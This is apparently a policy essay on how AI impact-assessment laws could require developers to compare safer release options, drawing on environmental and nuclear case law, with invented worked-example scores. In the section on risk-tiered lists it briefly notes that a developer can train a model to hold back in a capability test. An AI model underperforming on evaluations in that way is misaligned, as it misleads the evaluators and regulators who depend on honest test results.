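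Kilkenny County Council in Ireland wanted to extend a ring road across two protected nature sites on the River Nore. It had considered a bridge over the floodplain but dropped the idea early for a cheaper solution, and its impact statement did not examine the bridge in detail. An inspector for the national planning board asked for more information, including on the bridge, but the board approved the road a month later.

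The Court held that an alternative is a "main" one if it influences the project's environmental effects, however early the developer rejected it. The developer must supply information on the environmental impact of each such alternative and explain its choice. A rejected option needs only an outline, not the full assessment the project gets. The duty also covers options that officials or members of the public suggested, but only if the developer studied them.

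EU lawmakers chose this limit deliberately. Juliane Kokott, who advised the European Court of Justice on the case as its Advocate General, traced it to 1980, when the European Commission proposed to cover alternatives that seemed reasonably feasible and the member governments narrowed the text. Broader proposals failed again in the 1997 and 2014 revisions. Kokott found it unsatisfactory, at first sight, that so much depends on the developer. She added that an authority can demand alternatives itself, and that a separate directive requires them for public plans and programmes, which partly fills the gap.

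An AI law on this pattern would be easy to obey, because the company would mostly be reporting work it had already done. If its launch team had compared general release with vetted access and preferred general release for the revenue, the assessment would have to describe both options and their risks. The obvious way to avoid describing alternatives is to study only the preferred plan, which a cautious lawyer could advise the launch team to do. The assessment would then be short and accurate but nearly useless.

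### Three premises for a wide duty

The effects of a deployment mean little unless the assessment compares them with the effects of other options. The First Circuit (1979) noted that an earlier court had called alternatives the "linchpin" of NEPA. *Making Better Environmental Decisions* (2000), by the environmental scientist Mary O'Brien, goes further, arguing that people should compare alternatives instead of calculating how much risk is acceptable. In the worked example, general release's score of 60 looks excellent on its own, but restricted release scores 72.

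The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice underlies most countries' radiation rules, disagrees about the first step. Its Publication 103 (2007) treats a practice as justified if it does more good than harm. The commission says that finding the best of all available alternatives is beyond the responsibility of radiation-protection authorities, because radiation is often a small part of what is at stake. Someone choosing between a nuclear plant and a gas plant must also consider fuel prices and the climate, in which a radiation inspector has no special expertise. An AI safety agency likewise has no special expertise in deciding whether a hospital should buy a model or hire more nurses.

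After justification, the commission's next principle is optimisation, which requires keeping doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. That means comparing ways of carrying out the practice. In the AI example, general release would pass the justification test with its score of 60, but optimisation would then require the developer to consider restricted release and the redesign. So the radiation rules support leaving out remote alternatives to AI itself, but they don't support leaving out safer ways for a developer to release its own model.

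**Developers leave out options that cost them money.** Judge Buckley made this point about the airline in the Toledo case, and the Kilkenny bridge suggests that even a public body may do the same. Rehnquist would answer that objectors can supply what the developer omits. That worked fairly well in Kilkenny, where anyone could see the river and think of a bridge, but it works much less well when only the company's engineers know that a training run could have been done differently. But developers have an interest in finding alternatives that save them money, so this premise supports requiring the unprofitable ones by name more than it supports a longer list in general.

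**Options disappear early in a project.** Judge Wright relied on this in the breeder reactor case. But an early list includes some options that nobody yet understands well, which is the weakness *Vermont Yankee* identified. A developer can partly address this by recording what it rejected and why, as *Holohan* requires, and revisiting the entry if the evidence changes before release. Keeping the record takes little work while the engineers still remember their reasons.

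### Four premises for a narrow duty

**The list of possible alternatives has no natural end.** The Supreme Court raised this concern in *Vermont Yankee*, and the First Circuit accepted that no single rule fixes how many alternatives an agency must study. But the duty could still have a sensible limit. The 48 combinations for the cyber model differ in only three respects, so a developer could examine one change in each and then combine the most promising. In the example, adding restricted release to the list raises the best available score from 60 to 72, and adding a staged plan (three months of vetted access, then general release) raises it to 76.8. These figures are invented, but the fortieth option would probably matter less than the second in most cases.

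**Developers know little about other people's options.** The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in *Seven County* that an agency need not study the effects of projects it has no power over, and Judge MacKinnon had taken a similar view of oil imports in *Morton*. But the Court has never treated outside options as wholly irrelevant. In *Vermont Yankee*, it quoted *Morton* with approval on the narrower ground that an agency may skip remote and speculative options. Because a model on sale today is neither remote nor speculative, developers' limited knowledge justifies leaving forecasts of rivals' plans to a regulator, but developers should still test the products they can buy.

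**Delay is expensive.** Kavanaugh's opinion blames aggressive review under NEPA for fewer and costlier railways, wind turbines, houses and data centres. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". But the study does not seem to have been the main cause of delay to the railway in that case. The board published its draft statement in October 2020 and approved the project 14 months later. The lawsuit then lasted until May 2025, and construction had still not begun.

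The example shows how much delay a comparison can justify. Suppose the study delays a finished model by one month and everything else stays the same. If it leads the developer to choose restricted release, the developer gains 12 but loses a month of that release, worth 3.6, for a net gain of 8.4. If the developer still chooses general release, it loses 4.5, which is 5 of benefit less 0.5 of ordinary misuse. The study is worthwhile on average only if the chance that it changes the decision exceeds 4.5 / (8.4 + 4.5), or about 35%. For a two-week study, the threshold is about 18%. If the developer does the study during safety testing, it doesn't delay the release, and even a small chance of changing the decision justifies it, apart from the cost of staff.

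**A safety threshold may be enough.** Anthropic's draft bill takes this approach, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued for it in the Limerick case and lost. The argument has some merit, because an alternative that offers no extra benefit can improve on the proposal by at most the harm the proposal would do. The improvement could be as large as 40 for a model with an expected harm of 40, but no more than 1 for a model with an expected harm of 1, and a single week of delay would offset a gain of 1.

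But the threshold has to be low for this to work. A threshold set at catastrophe, like the one in Anthropic's bill, leaves out a great deal of lesser harm. The premise supports excusing low-risk models from a long comparison, but not every model that a government would hesitate to ban.

### What the duty costs and changes

In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality reported that 1,276 impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 had taken an average of four and a half years from first notice to final decision, with a median of three and a half. A companion study found that final statements averaged 661 pages. The council's January 2025 update gave a median of between two and three years for recent statements. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that since 2023 Congress has limited statements to 150 pages and two years in ordinary cases.

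These figures don't isolate the time spent on alternatives, because they also include time when a sponsor is changing its plans or an agency is waiting for staff. But they do show that a traditional American review would be far too slow for a model with a useful life of 20 months, since even the two-year limit is longer than that. Comparing only a few options can be much quicker. At Limerick, the commission's staff added the missing study of reactor designs within six months.

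It is harder to establish whether the comparisons change decisions. John Ruple and Mark Capone (2016) compared the forecast effects of oil and gas projects in the western United States as first proposed and as officials approved them. The approved versions were generally forecast to do less damage. This kind of study can measure the change between proposal and approval, but it can't prove that the alternatives caused it, because other environmental laws pushed in the same direction and a company that expects to bargain may ask for more than it wants. The same method would be easy to use for AI if developers had to file their launch plans both before and after the assessment, though inflated initial proposals would be a problem there too.

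Anne Steinemann (2001) found that American agencies often excluded promising alternatives before the formal analysis began, sometimes through the way they defined the problem. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, Serge Taylor found that environmental specialists inside an agency had more influence when outside groups and courts could challenge its work. Case studies like these are better at explaining how a duty works than at measuring how often it does. Taylor's finding probably applies to AI companies too, since their safety staff compete with launch schedules. If so, a duty with no outside check would give those staff little help.

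In a 2021 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), Christopher Carrigan and Stuart Shapiro drew on interviews with people involved in rulemaking to examine how agencies find alternatives when they write regulations. They favour asking for outside suggestions early, because by the time an agency publishes a proposed rule it has already put a lot of work into one approach. Interviews show what participants believe, but no one can rerun a rulemaking with earlier advice to see whether the rule comes out differently. Agencies also differ from AI companies in having no product to sell, but the pressure to defend work already done is likely to be stronger in a company that has paid for a training run.

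None of these studies compares similar projects with and without the duty, so nobody knows whether a comparison changes 5% of decisions or 35%, roughly the range that matters in the delay calculation. Until this is known, the safest course for a legislature is to make the comparison quick and run it alongside other work, so that it is worth doing even if it seldom changes a decision.

### Four ways to write the list

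The table applies four possible rules to the cyber model. The scores come from the worked example and assume the developer adopts the best option on the list.

| Who or what sets the list | Options compared with general release | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| The statute | No release, a three-month delay, restricted release, a redesign | 72 |
| The developer | Whatever it studied, perhaps only no release | 60, or 72 if it studied restricted release |
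| A regulator, after public comment | The statute's four, plus suggestions such as the staged plan | 76.8, less the cost of any waiting |
| The assessed risk | No release and delay for every model; the regulator's list for high-risk ones | 76.8 if the model counts as high-risk, otherwise 66 |

*A fixed statutory list* is the easiest to enforce, because a clerk can see whether an entry is missing. It also includes the options that developers have most reason to omit. But it can become outdated, and a list that Congress wrote in 2022 might well have left out readable reasoning. It can also miss combinations, as the list above misses the staged plan because nobody thought to combine two of its entries. A catch-all entry for "any combination that scores better" would help a little, though a developer could easily claim to have found none.

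*A list chosen by the developer* uses the best information and costs the least. A company that wanted a good assessment would produce one this way, but any other company could compare general release only with no release, a comparison that favors general release by 60.

*A list set by a regulator* after public comment can include options that neither Congress nor the company thought of. Security researchers might suggest the staged plan, and hospitals could explain why vetted access would leave them out. But if the regulator needed two months and the model was already finished, the wait would reduce the staged plan's gain over immediate general release, 16.8, by about 9. The regulator should therefore settle the list during training, from a description of the model's expected abilities. Companies will reasonably object to publishing even that much, because rivals would learn what is coming.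 The regulator could consult the public once a year on a standard list for each type of dangerous ability and then adapt it to a particular model in confidence.

*A list that widens with assessed risk* concentrates effort where a safer option could help most, but it depends on the developer's own risk estimate. Suppose the longer list applies when expected harm exceeds 30. At a 10% chance of the hidden fault, the cyber model's expected harm is 40, so it qualifies. If the developer instead puts the chance at 6.5%, which no outsider could prove wrong, expected harm falls to 29.5 and the longer list no longer applies, even though restricted release would still score higher than general release, at 72 against 70.5.

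A law can avoid this by tying the longer list to something that others can test. For example, the longer list might apply if the model breaks into a practice network without human help. The regulator would choose the network, and an outside evaluator would run the test. A developer can still train a model to hold back in a test, or test it badly, but that is harder to hide than an optimistic probability. The two least burdensome rules can also work together. Every developer would cover a short statutory list and disclose whatever else it had studied, as *Holohan* requires, while a developer whose model broke into the network would have to cover the regulator's longer list. A company would then gain nothing by not studying restricted release, because the statute would require it to cover that option anyway.

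## What a developer must do with the comparison

Two laws could require the developer of the cyber model to consider the same alternatives but impose very different obligations. A procedural duty would let the developer choose general release even after finding a better option, while a substantive duty would forbid that choice. A legislature can also impose an intermediate duty, such as requiring the developer to give reasons for rejecting the better option or to satisfy an independent assessor.

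### Publishing, explaining, convincing an assessor

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) shows how little a duty to publish can require. A company wanted to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, in a national forest in Washington State. LexPlug's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* puts the public land involved at 3,900 acres. The resort threatened a large herd of mule deer, with estimated losses of 15% to 50%. The Ninth Circuit thought the Forest Service needed a complete plan for limiting the damage before it could issue a permit.

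The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the Forest Service had to discuss ways to limit the damage but did not have to adopt any. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that it could have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost, provided it had studied that loss properly. If an AI developer with the same duty chose the lower-scoring release, its customers, insurers and staff would at least know that it had found a better option.

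A duty to give reasons rules out some decisions but does not dictate the choice. Suppose the developer defends general release by saying that excluded users would lose 20 in benefit under restricted release. A reviewer could reject that explanation because the developer's own figures also show that restricted release would avoid 32 in harm. The developer might do better to argue that 20 is too low because small hospitals could not pass the vetting. If the loss were above 32, general release would score higher, and the reviewer could ask for evidence about the hospitals.

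An independent assessor can check the figures. If the assessor's tests put the chance of the hidden fault at 5% instead of 10%, the developer's choice of general release is sound after all. If the assessor agrees with 10%, the result depends on what satisfying the assessor legally requires. The assessor might only have to certify that the comparison is complete and the evidence supports its figures, which would leave the choice to the developer. An assessor who could also reject the choice would be close to a licensing authority.

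### Parks and wetlands

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a six-lane interstate highway through a 342-acre park in Memphis. Under the parkland rule in section 4(f), the Secretary of Transportation could approve the route only if no feasible and prudent alternative existed. The government argued that "prudent" required an ordinary weighing of costs. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that such a weighing would nearly always favor building through parks, because public land is cheap and nobody has to move out of it. He held that an alternative route was imprudent only if it involved truly unusual problems or costs of "extraordinary magnitudes". After the case went back to the government, the Secretary refused in 1973 to approve the route, and the interstate now goes around the park.

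Marshall's reasoning applies quite well to AI. General release brings the developer more revenue than restricted release, while strangers bear most of the harm. If lost revenue counted in the ordinary way, the developer could call almost any narrower release imprudent.

The wetland rule works differently. Under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, putting fill into a river or wetland requires a permit, normally from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Guidelines for Specification of Disposal Sites for Dredged or Fill Material* (1980) bar the permit if a practicable alternative would do less harm to the aquatic ecosystem without causing other serious environmental damage. The EPA (2019) counts an alternative as practicable if it is available and achievable, given its cost, existing technology, logistics and the project's overall purposes. According to the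 eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, land the applicant doesn't own can count if the applicant could reasonably obtain it.

If a project would fill a wetland or another specially protected site but doesn't need to be there, the Corps presumes that practicable alternatives exist elsewhere unless the applicant clearly shows otherwise. This presumption would apply to a shopping mall but not to a marina, which has to be beside the water. Under the rules, as reprinted by J. J. Keller Compliance Network, a project also fails if there isn't enough information for a reasonable judgement.

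An AI law could similarly presume that restricted release is practicable for any model that can break into a practice network without help. The developer would then have to show that the model's purpose requires open access. It might be able to show this for a tool meant for the thousands of volunteers who maintain free software, since many of them have no employer to vouch for them, but it would struggle to do so for a tool meant for banks.

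An alternative may still count after it is no longer available. Pyramid, a developer, wanted to build a shopping mall on a swamp in Attleboro, Massachusetts. A dry site nearby was on the market when Pyramid began its search, but a competitor acquired it before Pyramid applied for a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency, which can veto the Corps' permits, blocked the mall anyway, and the Second Circuit upheld the veto in *Bersani v. EPA* (1988). On that approach, a safer design available before training would still count afterwards. This would discourage developers from training first and comparing later, but it could also force a wasteful choice. In the earlier example, retraining a finished model scored only 35, against 60 for releasing it.

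### How each duty would treat the example model

The table assumes that the model's purpose is to help defenders find software flaws and that the developer's figures are right unless someone shows otherwise. REACH and the old rule on pathogen research also belong near the bottom, since both could stop an activity because of an alternative.

| Duty | Can general release go ahead? |
|---|---|
| Publish the comparison | Yes, with 72 and 60 on the record |
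| Give reasons | Yes, if the developer has a reason that its own evidence supports |
| Satisfy an assessor on the figures | Yes, once the assessor accepts the figures as sound |
| Show that no feasible and prudent alternative exists (*Overton Park*) | No, because losing 20 of benefit is not an extraordinary cost |
| Show that no less harmful practicable alternative exists (section 404) | No, because restricted release cuts the harm from 40 to 8 |

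The section 404 rule would exclude more than general release. It would require the developer to choose the practicable option that causes the least harm, regardless of any extra benefit the others offer. That option is restricted release of the redesigned model, which causes only 4 units of harm but scores 63, compared with 72 for restricted release of the original. The rule would also exclude the staged plan, which has the best score, 76.8, but causes about 20 units of harm.

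This is less of a problem for wetlands, because a mall on dry land can serve shoppers about as well as a mall on a swamp, but different releases of a model often bring different benefits. A legislature that wanted a power to refuse AI releases should therefore base it on the whole score, even though benefits are the hardest part to estimate.

### Long lists and strong duties

Each option added to a published comparison takes the developer some time to study. If the release can be refused because of the comparison, each added option also becomes another possible reason to block it, and some of those reasons will be based on mistakes.

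Suppose the developer's proposal is the best option, but each alternative has a 10% chance of wrongly appearing better. With four alternatives and independent errors, the chance that at least one wrongly appears better is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With the 47 alternatives left from the earlier list of 48, it is above 99%. Errors in such estimates are usually correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still rise as the list got longer.

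Untested designs add to the difficulty. Including a page on an untested design, such as a Scientist AI, in a published comparison does no harm. But if a regulator had to refuse every model when such a design might be better, it could refuse nearly all of them without good evidence.

A law can reduce the problem by allowing refusal only when one of a few named alternatives beats the proposed deployment by a clear margin. With a margin of 10, for example, general release could be refused in favor of restricted release, which leads by 12, but not in favor of the redesign, which leads by 5. A very long list can also fail under a weak duty, because a reader may miss the one good option among 48.

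### Who could check the comparison

| Who checks | Access needed | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification organisation | Full test results, launch papers and staff | Model testing, security, and knowledge of what excluded users would lose |
| Embedded evaluator | Meetings and drafts from before training onwards | Enough engineering knowledge to notice a design nobody tried |
| Regulator | Full assessments from every developer | Testing staff, and people who can forecast rivals' releases |
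| Court | The record from the time of the decision | Skill in testing reasons against that record |
| Public | The options, the reasons and the main figures | Varied: hospitals know what they would lose, and security researchers may know a missing safeguard |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would license outside assessors called **independent verification organisations**. The largest developers would have to give these assessors unredacted records and access to staff, and the assessors would have to report any serious limit on that access. Smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own framework. Such an audit could confirm that a developer made the comparison it had promised, but would not establish whether the comparison was any good.

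The developer would choose and pay its assessor. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and expects reputation and the threat of losing a licence to keep assessors rigorous. He says developers will avoid assessors who are slow, incompetent or expensive, but an assessor can be lenient without being any of these. The threat of losing a licence would also work less well for comparisons than for safety failures, because a catastrophe would expose the assessor's mistake but nobody sees the better release that a company never made.

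*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on a proposal from OpenAI, suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. It also notes that the government's evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model, and that developers could release the model if the evaluator missed a deadline. Under that rule, an understaffed regulator would not delay any release, and the developer's duty would again amount to little more than publication.

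Embedded evaluators could see alternatives while the company can still adopt them. Actualno reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have taken steps to bring them in. An evaluator who works beside the engineers every day may come to share their view of the launch date. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each of its inspectors is stationed at a power plant for much the same reason. An evaluator would also need the right to send an objection to the regulator without the company's permission.

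A regulator that has to ask for documents after something goes wrong may wait a long time. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A law that made the full file a condition of release would give a developer a reason to hand it over promptly.

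Courts also need a record. In *Overton Park*, the justices would not rely on affidavits that officials had written for the lawsuit, and sent the case back for review of the material the Secretary had when he decided. Judges can review such a record without estimating the chance of a software fault, although deference now limits how closely they examine it.

### Secrets

A developer has good reason to protect some of the material in a useful comparison, because rivals could learn its launch dates and training methods, and attackers could learn which safeguards it considered weak. The FRONTIER Act therefore has developers publish a redacted version and keep an unredacted copy. The government could inspect the full text of the outside assessor's report, and officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days.

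Khan criticized OpenAI's proposal because it would let a developer decide for itself what to withhold, with nobody to settle disputes. The bill improves on that proposal but still has two weak points for a duty to compare alternatives. Researchers and journalists could not request a review of a redaction themselves. Developers could also remove details to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a term that fairly describes half the entries in a comparison of safeguards.

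For the cyber model, the public version could list the options, explain the choice and show that restricted release scored about 10 to 15 points higher. The confidential version would contain the successful attacks, the thresholds that trigger the safeguards and the release schedule. The company would lose little, and outsiders could still see that it had rejected the higher-scoring option.

Complete secrecy can prevent courts from checking whether an assessment complies with the law. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), residents wanted the Navy to publish an impact statement on storing nuclear weapons. The Supreme Court held that judges could not make the Navy reveal whether it planned to store any, and therefore could not check whether it had complied with NEPA. If an AI comparison has to stay wholly secret, only a reviewer with clearance can check it.

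Companies can also claim that forced disclosure takes their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the court recognised trade secrets as property. But a company could not demand compensation if it had submitted data to sell its product, knowing that the government might disclose them, though it had a stronger claim if it had been promised confidentiality. An AI law should therefore specify from the start what the government may publish.

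### Facts and opinions

An AI impact assessment law would make a private company write about its own product, and the First Amendment limits compelled speech. NEPA offers little guidance on that limit because it makes the government write about its own decisions. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been fairly tolerant of rules that make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. They are much stricter about compelled opinions on disputed subjects.

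*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is the decision most likely to trouble a drafter. California had required online businesses to assess whether a product's design could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking this requirement. The judges reasoned that it forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject and enlisted them as censors for the state. They reached this conclusion even though the reports were confidential, so an AI law could not rely on confidentiality alone.

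The judges left room for other risk reports. They objected mainly to the kind of risk this one covered, that children would see speech the state disliked. They contrasted reporting on that risk with a duty to report how many privacy requests a company had received. A court could distinguish a report on the danger that a model breaks into a hospital network, because breaking in does not express an unpopular idea. It would be harder to distinguish a report on whether a chatbot gives harmful advice.

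Later rulings point in a similar direction. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. In November 2025 it temporarily blocked a California law that required companies to report their financial risks from climate change, but it let a companion law on greenhouse gas figures stand during the appeal. The court gave no reasons, though the split fits the distinction between opinion and fact. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that requires AI developers to describe their training data. The developer xAI had challenged the law as compelled speech and a taking of trade secrets.

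A comparison of alternatives contains both kinds of statement:

| Mostly fact | Mostly opinion |
|---|---|
| Which options the developer studied, and when | Which option is best |
| How often a safeguard failed in a specified test | The chance of a fault that nobody has found |
| What a training run cost | How much society would lose from a narrower release |

The scores of 60 and 72 therefore rest largely on opinion. A law could reduce the problem by requiring the developer to hand over the estimates it had already made for its own use. The launch team's 10% risk estimate may be only a guess, but it is a fact that the team made it. Alternatively, the law could require the developer to supply the test results and leave the assessor to write the conclusion. Either approach is less complete than making the developer argue its case, and requiring companies to hand over their estimates would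 give a cautious company another reason not to write them down.

A permit requirement might be easier to defend against this objection than a duty to publish. A drug company has to argue that its product is safe before selling it, and courts normally treat that kind of report as incidental to regulating the sale. But refusing a permit raises a separate free speech problem, because some courts have treated computer code as speech. A developer that wanted to publish its weights could argue that the refusal was government censorship.

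### When Congress overrides the states

A federal law could still override a state duty that survives these challenges. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot override a state statute without authority from Congress. The FRONTIER Act would provide some authority to override state rules on risk disclosure. King approves of the bill's limits, which generally leave states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

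Under that division, federal law would probably preempt a state duty to publish the comparison, but a state ban on general release where restricted release is practicable might survive as a rule about deployment. That result would be strange, because the ban is the harsher of the two. A state's simplest response is to persuade Congress to exempt comparisons of alternatives from preemption, which would not contradict any duty in the bill.

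Companies are right that fifty different lists would waste effort. But Khan warns that overriding state laws before the federal standards are ready would leave a period with neither in force. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state duty lapse only when a federal duty to compare alternatives takes effect.

### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This request is much broader than any duty to compare alternatives. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm from systems they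 do not understand. They rely heavily on executives' own warnings. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling by the following day.

The groups are asking the judge to impose the no-action alternative on five developers at once. None of the five could then use the common defence that another defendant would release a similar model anyway. The order would not cover foreign companies or models that people have already downloaded.

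Alternatives could still matter to the public nuisance claim. California courts weigh the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, and can consider how practical it would have been to avoid the harm. Evidence that a company had rejected a safer release would help the groups. The companies could use the same evidence to argue for a narrower order, since a judge who knows of a workable restricted release has less reason to forbid every release.

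Other plaintiffs have asked for conditions instead of a complete halt. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Judges could more easily write such conditions if developers had already described and tested the available options. Without that record, judges would have to rely on experts hired by each side after the dispute began.
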